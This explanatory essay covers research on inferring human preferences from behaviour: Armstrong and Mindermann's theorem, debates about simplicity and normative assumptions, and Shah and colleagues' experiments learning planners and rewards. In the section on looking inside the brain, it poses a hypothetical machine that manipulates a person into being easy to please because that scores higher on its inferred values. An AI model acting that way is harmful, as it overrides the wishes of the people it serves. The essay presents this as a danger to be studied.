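The theorem concerns what a machine can know, but the designers of a helpful machine care about what it does. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the total reward that the best policy would have earned and the total that the machine's policy earns. Writing m for the machine's policy and V for expected total reward:

Reg(m, r) = max V(m′, r) − V(m, r)

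where the maximum is over all policies m′. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and proved a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann carry over to this setting. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

To see where the half comes from, take the reward function r with the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals, and its negative, −r. Under r, the machine's regret is the distance from its total up to the best total. Under −r, the best and worst policies swap places, so its regret is the distance from that same total down to the worst. These two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one must be half the gap or more.

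Suppose the machine orders dinner for the cake eater. If it orders cake when cake is worth −1 and salad 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it orders salad when the values are swapped, its regret is also 2. If it tosses a coin, its average reward is 0 under either reward function, so its regret is 1, which is half the maximum and the lowest any policy can guarantee.

The bound means that there is a bad case behaviour can't rule out, but it gives no reason to think that case is likely. Anyone who knows that people tend to enjoy what they order would guess that the person prefers cake, but that guess relies on knowledge about planners that is deliberately left out of the theorem.

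### Three explanations of a cake eater

Machine-learning researchers have a standard response to theorems of this kind, which they call no-free-lunch theorems. If every hypothesis is allowed, nothing can be learned, so they favour simple hypotheses. A planner that ignores everything a person wants looks contrived, and one might expect a preference for simplicity (Occam's razor) to remove it. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is an argument that it doesn't. It uses three pairs, which they call degenerate:

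| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a machine maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perverse: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |

All three pairs predict cake every time. The greedy pair works for any policy, because its reward function gives 1 to whatever the person would do in each state and 0 to everything else. The perverse pair negates both the planner and the reward function.

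A fourth explanation is that the person wants to be healthy, so salad is worth 0.6 to them and cake only 0.2, but they give in to temptation when cake is on the table. A machine that acted on this explanation would serve salad.

The perverse pair happens to lead to the same advice here, but it would lead to different advice about other things the person does that day. For example, they step out of the way of traffic, which under the perverse pair means they would rather be hit. A machine maximising the greedy pair's reward would copy the person's choices, including the cake, and could never improve on them. A machine using the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for the person.

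### Why simplicity does not pick out the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because almost any program that prints them must contain them. A machine with a simplicity prior gives more probability to explanations with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

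The argument starts from any compatible pair, including the simplest. A program that contains D and r can apply D to r to produce the policy, π, and a few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the program wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward function that is always zero. For the greedy pair, it adds a reward function that runs π and checks whether the action matches, and a planner that searches for the highest reward. The perverse pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. Because these steps are short and work for any person's policy, the degenerate pairs can never be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

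In a made-up example, the simplest pair for some person takes 1,000,000 bits and the conversions never add more than 200, so all three degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200 bits. An explanation like the friend's, extended to everything the person does, might take 1,050,000 bits. A machine that halved the probability for each extra bit would effectively rule out the friend's explanation.

A related argument applies even to a planner and reward function, D and r, that everybody accepts as the right pair. Any planner D has a counterpart, −D, that treats each reward function as D would treat its negative. Applying −D to −r therefore gives the same policy as applying D to r. The double negation adds only a few symbols, so the two pairs are nearly equal in complexity. But a machine that maximised −r would pursue whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

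Readers have proposed other measures of simplicity. One could count running time as well as length, which would penalise a greedy planner because it must run the person's policy 20 times to score a menu of 20 dishes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair runs no slower than the policy, and that a greedy planner with access to the reward function's code could find the copy of the policy inside it and run that copy once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's would favour the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not, for example, a mixture that uses the indifferent pair for lunches and the greedy pair for dinners.

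Rohin Shah, introducing a version of the argument that Armstrong posted on LessWrong, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation (the penalties that machine-learning researchers place on complicated models), though Shah thought it suggested that those would fail too.

### The step that remains a conjecture

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add no more than some small number of bits, c. They rely on intuition for how small c must be. This imprecision matters less than it might, because ordinary languages can all express a search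 for the largest number in a few lines. Someone would already have to know the correct pair to design a language that favours it.

The proof has a larger gap. It shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that negating a pair hardly changes its complexity, but not that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In the numerical example, the friend's explanation might itself be the 1,000,000-bit program. The degenerate pairs could then be up to 200 bits longer, and a machine that halved the probability for each extra bit would give the friend's explanation a much higher probability than any of them.

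Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing claim a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A sensible account of a person has to specify their biases in detail. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would give the size of this effect for each product and each person. By contrast, the degenerate pairs specify almost nothing about mistakes, and the greedy pair treats the person as making none.

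This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but so are a person's behaviour and any program that reproduces it. For the conjecture to hold, the sensible pair must contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people looking at the same behaviour divide it differently into planning and preferences. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the sensible division depends on the culture and history of the person making it, the policy alone can't determine it.

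They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. They regard this as an indication, not a proof.

The question is whether a short procedure can derive a sensible account of a person's mistakes from their behaviour. If brains contain something like goals and a separate process that pursues them, the shortest program that produces the behaviour might have the same structure, and preferring simple programs would then help to find it. If Christiano is right that behaviour comes from a messy collection of evolved processes, an interpreter adds the division into goals and mistakes, and describing the interpreter's standards takes extra bits. The disagreements between cultures support the second view, although people can also disagree about questions that have a definite answer.

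### Reviewers' objections and a comparison with physics

One of the three published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) praised it as a theoretical motivation for modelling human irrationality. Another complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans. That reviewer also observed that existing methods for choosing among reward functions perform well enough, and come with some guarantees, even if they don't recover the true one. The lack of experiments hardly affects a theorem about unlimited data, but it does matter for the conjecture. The comment about performance is fair when the aim is to do a task as well as the demonstrator. It applies less when the aim is to do better, because the machine must then decide which of the demonstrator's actions were mistakes.

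The third reviewer argued that the no-free-lunch theorem was already in the work of Everitt and colleagues, so the paper's novelty lay in its argument about simplicity. The submitted version of that argument used a constant with no upper bound, and the results would have little content if the constant were large. It also assumed, without justification, that an account of the person's biases was complex even given their policy. After reading the response, the reviewer found this assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the theorem.

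A broader objection is that the argument would apply equally against Occam's razor in every other field. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and these explanations also have degenerate versions, such as a law stating that exactly these events happen. Physicists still rely on simplicity to find good theories. Anyone who accepts the argument about preferences therefore seems to need to explain why physics is different.

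Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, and an engineer could use either to build the same satellite. Two explanations of a person can also predict the same behaviour for ever, but if they assign the person different reward functions, a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

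A reader's comment on the post gives two examples. A machine might conclude that a person who drinks a lot of coffee would rather not, and drinks it only because they can't wake up otherwise. It might also conclude that a person who has never tried heroin really wants it and is mistaken to abstain, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Both conclusions treat some of the person's behaviour as revealing their preferences and the rest as error. Most people would accept the first conclusion and be horrified by the second, but the behaviour is consistent with both.

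This reply explains why the choice matters more for preferences than for physics, but Armstrong still needs the conjecture to prove that choosing by simplicity gives the wrong answer. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong explained the difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Satisfying a person's preferences is a different task, and success at prediction doesn't show that someone is doing it well.

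### Normative assumptions

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

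For example, suppose someone eats cake and then says "I wish I'd had the salad". The remark is itself behaviour, and the person might be sincere, polite or hoping for reassurance. Most people would say the person made a mistake, which relies on the normative assumption that regret is a sign of error. Posts from 2017 linked to *Humans have no values* discuss this as a candidate assumption, along with ones about people's answers, emotions and narratives.

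In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong argued that the theorem feels so implausible partly because the people we interpret are very similar to us compared with all the minds that could exist. Even the aliens in Star Trek are slight variants or exaggerations of modern humans. A shared way of reading minds can therefore work well among people without being easy to write down for a machine. Agreement among people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they would agree just as much if their shared assumptions were wrong.

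One commenter on that post objected that the mathematics never ties "values" to anything observable, and that if the term can mean anything, it is no surprise that a person can have any values. This describes the theorem accurately, and defining values in terms of some observation would remove the ambiguity. But somebody would have to choose the definition, and the behaviour it was meant to interpret couldn't justify that choice, so the commenter's remedy is in practice a normative assumption.

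People disagree about how many such assumptions a machine needs. In the comments on Armstrong's LessWrong post, one person described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Most people would consider that enough to reject a reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed. The commenter proposed collecting many clear examples of things people do and don't want, then looking for simple reward functions that fit them. Others suggested requiring the planner to be quick to compute and much better than chance at getting what the person wants.

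Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints remove the degenerate pairs, but expected many unreasonable pairs to remain, some of them simpler than the right one. He thought designers would have to keep adding constraints until they had, in effect, written the right reward function by hand. The commenter doubted this and asked why the examples wouldn't generalise, as they do elsewhere in machine learning. The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it covers only the case with no constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair" and hope that minimal assumptions will be sufficient given enough data. They describe an early version of the experiments by Shah and colleagues as a promising first try.

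Another proposal is to let people choose the assumptions. *New year, new research agenda post* sets the goal of modelling humans in a way that includes their preferences about how they are modelled. The cake eater might want a machine to rely more on what they say in the morning than on what they do at dinner. But the machine must still infer those preferences from something the person says or does, so it needs at least one assumption to begin with.

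A more radical criticism is that there may be no correct planner and reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible. If the paper is right, the two are at best a convenient summary of a person, and designers would have to specify the summary's purpose before they could judge it.

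### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about policies, so it does not rule out examining how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls.

She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and she calls because she trusts his confidence and expects him to win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet her decision to call fits both.

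If Alice were a computer program, an observer could work out her motive from the code, even though her action is the same either way. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But the observer has to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. Neurons have no labels, so deciding what a pattern of brain activity represents requires further assumptions.

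Watching Alice on other occasions, such as when she already knew Bob's cards, would help a human observer too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but note that such an observer already makes many normative assumptions about her.

Armstrong's post on LessWrong gives an example in which even a complete and clearly labelled program isn't enough to show what an agent wants. A simple agent presses one button over and over. If somebody else presses a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and another press of the switch makes it change back. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change what it wants. Nothing in the program favours any of these readings. Humans probably have more internal structure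 to interpret, but the example counts against the idea that a complete description of the mechanism must always be enough.

The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the machine can influence the person whose behaviour it is interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting sales that people really like the products. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 50 units to them, but the machine could instead make them very easy to please. That change is worth 49.8 units by their original wishes, or 100 if their new wishes count as what they really wanted. Even if the machine gives the second interpretation only a 1% probability, changing the person has an expected value of about 50.3, so it would go ahead.

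Vanessa Kosoy is more optimistic about inferring goals from programs. *The learning theoretic agenda* reviews Kosoy's research programme as of 2023, which includes a mathematical test of whether a program is an agent and what its utility function is. Roughly, a candidate utility function scores higher if randomly chosen policies would rarely do as well on it as the program does, and lower the more complex it is. None of the degenerate pairs scores well on this test. The indifferent pair gains nothing because every policy does equally well when all rewards are zero. The perverse pair does badly because most random policies would do better than the person. "Do what I did" is hard to match by chance, but it is penalised for being about as complex as the behaviour it explains.

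The test relies on the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. This is plausible for people most of the time, and much weaker than assuming noisy rationality, but behaviour can't confirm it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that human actions might be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. If so, a machine that assumes people are better than chance at getting what they want would infer that they want that future.

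The mathematics is also unfinished. A reader of *The learning theoretic agenda* asked whether a utility function could change in situations far from the agent's actual behaviour without making its policy less optimal. The reply conceded that a conjecture in the agenda was false as stated, because the utility can be set to zero after an action the agent never takes, and suggested possible repairs. Similarly, even if we assume that a person who has never gone near an ocean plans perfectly, their behaviour leaves open how much they would enjoy sailing.

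## Learning the planner from demonstrations

If nobody can list the biases that matter, a machine might learn the planner from the same behaviour it uses to learn the reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) notes that accurate models of human behaviour are still an open research topic after decades of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and behavioural economics. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes act to communicate a goal instead of achieving it. A machine that treats every movement as an attempt to reach the goal would misread someone who only gestures towards a cup.

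Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a wrong guess about the planner can also be worse than no evidence at all. A learned planner could in principle reproduce any bias a person has, including those psychologists haven't named. Designers wouldn't have to decide in advance whether the student with the late paper is showing the planning fallacy or hyperbolic discounting. The approach would suit an assistant that watches someone for a while before it starts to help.

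Most methods still assume a planner. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), for example, treats knowing the true relationship between a person's policy and reward as necessary for inferring the reward. Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of learning the planner from behaviour in 2019. Shah told Filan that the idea was to "throw deep learning at the problem" and see whether that was reasonable.

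### The assumptions that replace a full model

Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so Shah and colleagues began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. A planner that ignores rewards and returns the observed behaviour would then need a separate rule for every environment, which would make it complicated.

The code implements this assumption by using one neural network for all the environments, with a small penalty on large weights. Shah admitted to Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same planner", because a long list of separate rules is technically a single planner too. He was relying on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions, and thought any method of learning from the past has to rely on something similar.

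Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. People have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task, so their biases probably differ between tasks. The student who underestimates how long a paper takes may be very good at estimating how long dinner takes to cook.

This assumption still allows the reversed explanation described earlier, because a person could plan in reverse in every environment. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two ways to rule it out. One was to assume that the person is close to optimal. The other was to assume that the machine already knows what the person wants in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the person plans.

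Filan suggested that researchers could ensure they know exactly what someone wants by paying them in lottery tickets, a method borrowed from experiments in economics. To someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas $200 may be worth less than twice as much as $100. However, researchers can hand out only a limited number of tickets, and the method assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, which they often don't.

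### A neural network built to plan

Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a value iteration network, a type of neural network that Tamar, Wu and colleagues designed to learn to plan (*Value Iteration Networks*, 2016). Value iteration is the repeated Bellman update described earlier.

On a grid, each square's value depends only on its own reward and the values of nearby squares. Tamar and colleagues noticed that a convolutional network, widely used to recognise images, does almost the same arithmetic as a planner calculating these values. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across an image and calculates a weighted sum at each position, and a max-pooling layer keeps the largest of several numbers. In a value iteration network, the image is a map of the rewards. Each action has its own set of weights, which act as discounted transition probabilities, and the pooling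 layer keeps the value of the best action. Each run through the two layers is one round of planning.

A bias can then appear as a change in the weights. Suppose a move to the right succeeds 80% of the time and slips up or down 10% of the time each. The square to the right has a value of 10, the one above 0 and the one below −30. Leaving out discounting and immediate rewards, the value of moving right is

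0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−30) = 5

If a safe detour is worth 7, a good planner takes it. With weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, the same calculation gives the risky path a value of 9, so a planner with those weights takes the risky path. Training the network on an overconfident person's choices can push its weights toward these values, even though no designer has specified overconfidence.

The network can be trained because the whole calculation is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to any weight would change the predicted actions. Tamar and colleagues trained their network on optimal routes through grids with random obstacles. It handled new grids better than ordinary networks that go straight from the map to an action.

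But the network plans imperfectly. In an experiment in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a value iteration network often stopped moving where no neighbouring square looked better. Shah's version ran for ten rounds, which he thought was too few for perfectly optimal planning. When it was learning badly, he tried to work out by hand which weights would produce an optimal policy, and found that none could. He added another convolutional layer to the part that processes rewards, and the trained network then did much better.

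### Two training operations and two algorithms

Each environment i has a world model wᵢ, a reward function rᵢ and an observed policy πᵢ. The network f, with weights θ, takes the world model and reward function and predicts a policy. Training tries to minimise the total mismatch between the predicted and observed policies:

Σ L(f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ), πᵢ)

L is the cross-entropy, the average log loss on the person's actions. If the person always turns left at a junction, the loss there falls as the network gives that turn a higher probability.

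The program can use the same formula to train the planner, the rewards, or both at once. To train only the planner, it keeps the rewards fixed and adjusts θ. To train only the rewards, it keeps θ fixed and adjusts the reward of each square. For instance, if raising the reward of a square beyond the left turn makes the predicted left turn more likely, the program raises that reward a little and calculates again.

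Algorithm 1 is for the case where the machine knows some of the rewards:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Fix the planner, and train the rewards on the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, and assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. Generate random environments with random rewards, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the planner to imitate those optimal policies.
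3. Fix the planner, and find the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour.
4. Starting from that planner and those rewards, train both together.

The last step of Algorithm 2 does not force the planner to stay near optimal. Shah and colleagues relied on training to stop at a nearby solution before it reached a reversed one. Filan pointed out that the strength of the near-optimality assumption therefore depends on incidental choices such as how long training runs, and suggested a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner's weights. Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

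### The experiment

The environments were randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls on up to half of them. Seven squares, all reachable from the start, carried a positive or negative reward. A simulated person could move in four directions or stay put, and any move might slip sideways.

The simulated people were of six kinds: optimal agents, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and the myopic (short-sighted), overconfident and underconfident agents described earlier. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula instead of always taking the action it valued most, which made twelve demonstrators.

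For each demonstrator, the machine received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of these, with their rewards, to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used all 8,000 without rewards, plus another 7,000 simulated from an optimal planner for its starting point. Shah and colleagues ran everything ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

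They compared these algorithms with the two usual assumptions, optimality and noisy rationality. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational planner, then held it fixed while inferring the rewards. Assuming optimality is therefore the same as running Algorithm 2 without its final step.

The score was the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Shah told Filan that a good score mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward, although it also helped to know about rewards along the way. The score is therefore a fairly lenient test of whether the machine has inferred everything the person wants.

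### What learning the planner achieved

Over all twelve demonstrators, assuming optimality scored 67.0% and assuming noisy rationality scored 79.7%. Algorithm 1 scored 89.5%. Algorithm 2 scored 86.4%, or 85.0% in a version that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards. The appendix to the paper gives the scores for each demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy rationality | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 (joint) | Algorithm 2 (alternating) | Exact planner |
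|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 8.7 |
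| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **85.0** | **71.9** |

The averages support the hypothesis that learning a planner works better than assuming a wrong one. But the results for individual demonstrators suggest that most of the gain came from coping with noise, and much less from correcting systematic bias. For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality and Algorithm 1 both average 86.6%. For the six with noise, assuming optimality averages about 47% and Algorithm 1 about 92%.

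A designer who knows whether a person chooses noisily, but nothing about their biases, could assume optimality for the first six demonstrators and noisy rationality for the rest. This approach would average 85.7%. Algorithm 2 scores less than a point higher, and Algorithm 1 scores 3.8 points higher. Nearly all of Algorithm 1's gain comes from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated planners, where it scores more than 20 points higher than assuming noisy rationality. These two results are the best evidence in the experiment that a machine can learn a systematic bias and correct for it.

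Shah and colleagues suggest why the other biases mattered so little. As long as a person eventually reaches the best square, a machine that assumes the person plans optimally can identify that square, go there and stay, earning nearly the maximum reward. This works even if the person is overconfident and takes a risky path there. The same bias could do more harm in a task where success depends on how a person trades off several goals along the way, and a learned planner might help more there.

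Knowing the rewards for 7,000 tasks improved the average by only about 3 points over Algorithm 2. Shah told Filan he was surprised that the difference wasn't much larger. The paper suggests that Algorithm 2, unlike Algorithm 1, gained from starting near an optimal planner, since most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. The two assumptions are compatible, but Shah and colleagues didn't test an algorithm that used both.

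### Good predictions with useless rewards

When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point from Algorithm 2, its score fell to 2.6% with joint training and −3.9% with alternating training. A machine pursuing a random reward function would score near zero, because positive and negative rewards were about equally common. So the ambiguity between planners and rewards matters in practice, even when one network has to fit the behaviour in 8,000 grids.

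Shah and colleagues also measured how well each learned planner and reward function predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved. Joint training without the optimal starting point predicted best for all twelve demonstrators, even though it was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. It predicted between 62% and 73% of actions correctly, against 55% to 63% for Algorithm 1.

The result supports Christiano's warning that researchers can't choose an error model by its predictive accuracy. Shah and colleagues could detect the failure only because they had written the true rewards themselves.

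The score is 2.6% in all twelve rows. This suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what the demonstrator did, and that the planner had encoded most of the information about their behaviour.

### Did approximation cost more than learning gained?

Shah and colleagues conclude in the paper's abstract that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. To measure this loss, they replaced the network with value iteration, slightly altered to make it differentiable. The altered version replaces the maximum of several values with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For values of 10 and 8, this gives 10.13 instead of 10.

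With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%. The paper compares this with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the 86.2% seems to be a mistake, because the appendix gives that score for the alternating version. Algorithm 2 as the paper defines it, which trains the planner and rewards jointly, scored 88.5%. Approximation therefore lost about 10 or 11 points for this demonstrator. Across all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 beat assuming noisy rationality by about 10 points and assuming optimality by more than 22, so "dwarfed" is too strong.

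The full table weakens the claim further. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averages 71.9%, which is worse than both learning algorithms and worse than a network that assumes noisy rationality. It averages 95.8% on demonstrators without noise and 48.1% on those with noise, where its scores range from 8.7% for two demonstrators to 92.1% for the underconfident one.

The paper doesn't explain this collapse, but the table contains a clue. In all six noisy rows, the exact planner scores within 6 points of the network that assumes optimality. Both are fixed in advance, so neither can adapt to a person who often chooses actions it ranks as inferior, and planning more exactly doesn't correct a wrong assumption about that person. It remains unclear why noise did so little harm when the demonstrator was underconfident or myopic.

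The methods in those two columns make similar assumptions about the person, so comparing them also gives a better estimate of how much approximation reduces performance. Without noise, the exact planner beats the network by about 9 points. This loss is substantial, and it outweighs the benefit of learning when the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. For the noisy demonstrators, adapting to the person helped far more than exact planning.

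The table omits an important rival, which is exact planning combined with a model of noise that suits the noisy demonstrators. Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume noisy rationality wouldn't need a neural network to do the planning, and would do better without one. If exact planning added the same 9 points to the network that assumes noisy rationality, its average would rise from 79.7% to about 89%, level with Algorithm 1. This is a rough guess, because approximation may worsen some planners' results more than others'. But it supports the more modest conclusion, which Shah and colleagues also drew, that machines would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known facts about human bias, at least until neural networks got better at planning.

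### How far the results extend to people

The demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single bias that stayed the same in every grid. There was also far more data than one person could supply. Each grid had at least 98 open squares, so 8,000 complete policies specify what the demonstrator would do in at least 784,000 situations. The algorithms can work with samples of behaviour instead of complete policies, but the paper doesn't test how much that would reduce their accuracy.

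Filan also objected that many human errors come from false beliefs about the world, whereas the simulated person, like the machine, knew the layout of each grid. The student, for example, was wrong about how long a paper takes to write. Shah replied that one can treat a false belief as part of the planner, which takes in the true situation, distorts it and plans with the distorted version. His network could do this only in a limited way. It could learn one distorted chance of slipping, because the true chance was the same in every grid. But people's beliefs depend on what they have seen and been told, and change as they learn.

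In the same 2020 conversation, Shah partly defended noisy rationality. He thought a useful model of a person needs to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions above worse ones, and the Boltzmann formula does both. He still expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and to reach wrong conclusions where people make systematic mistakes.

Shah had started work on the paper believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, and that researchers therefore needed to give it the right one. By 2020 he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He preferred the idea of an assistant that is unsure what people want and keeps checking. If someone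 asked it to design a city, it might read about urban planning, survey future residents and present its plans for comment. He thought inferring goals from demonstrations would be much less than a fifth of what it did.

Shah had expressed similar doubts in a summary for the Alignment Forum, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he worked, announced in *Rohin Publishes "Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously"* (2019). He wrote that specific models of bias would probably work better in the near term, because learned planners needed much more accurate networks. He still expected the ambiguity between planners and rewards to be a problem mainly in theory, and his doubts were about learning the planner as a way to deal with it.

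### Later attempts to avoid the loss

Building better planning networks is one way to reduce the loss from approximation. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) extends the architecture far beyond the ten rounds that Shah used. More rounds let information about a distant reward reach the person's square. But a network that plans further ahead is not necessarily better at representing someone who plans badly, and greater depth does not help separate the planner from the reward function.

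Schwarzer and colleagues removed the planner. Like Algorithm 1, their method starts with examples of behaviour for which the rewards are known. Algorithm 1 learns to predict behaviour from rewards, then searches for the rewards that would produce a new piece of behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues instead trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and true reward of each state.

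When several reward functions could explain the same behaviour, this training leads the network towards their average, weighted by how often each occurred in the examples. Suppose the same route through a grid appears in many training tasks, and the final square was worth 10 in half of them and 2 in the other half. The network's best prediction for anyone who takes that route is 6. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a machine using these predictions would do as well on average as the observed behaviour allows.

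They also tested the method on the grids and simulated people from the 2019 paper. For every type of demonstrator, it came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1. They think it did better because it avoids errors from the imperfect planning network and from searching through that network for a reward function. They also suggest that 5,000 policy-reward pairs may be enough for a general-purpose network to work without built-in knowledge of planning.

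Their other tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the destination without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place in the demonstrations, because the training examples showed how the wrong place related to the right one.

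These results show that learning from biased people doesn't have to bring the loss Shah and colleagues found. They don't solve the harder problem that Algorithm 2 attempted, in which the machine knows none of the rewards. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks and labelled 10,000 states in each with their true reward. When the tasks were cut to 80 and the labelled states to 100, performance on a harder pick-and-place test fell from 0.78 to 0.02, where 1 means reaching the goal. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the method sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, which the robot could exploit.

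The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the people it serves must make the same kinds of mistakes as the people it learned from. It never produces a separate planner, so nobody can inspect what it has learned about people's biases or correct a learned bias by hand. Its demonstrations came from programs, as in the 2019 experiments. With a real person, someone would first have to establish the true rewards for the training tasks.

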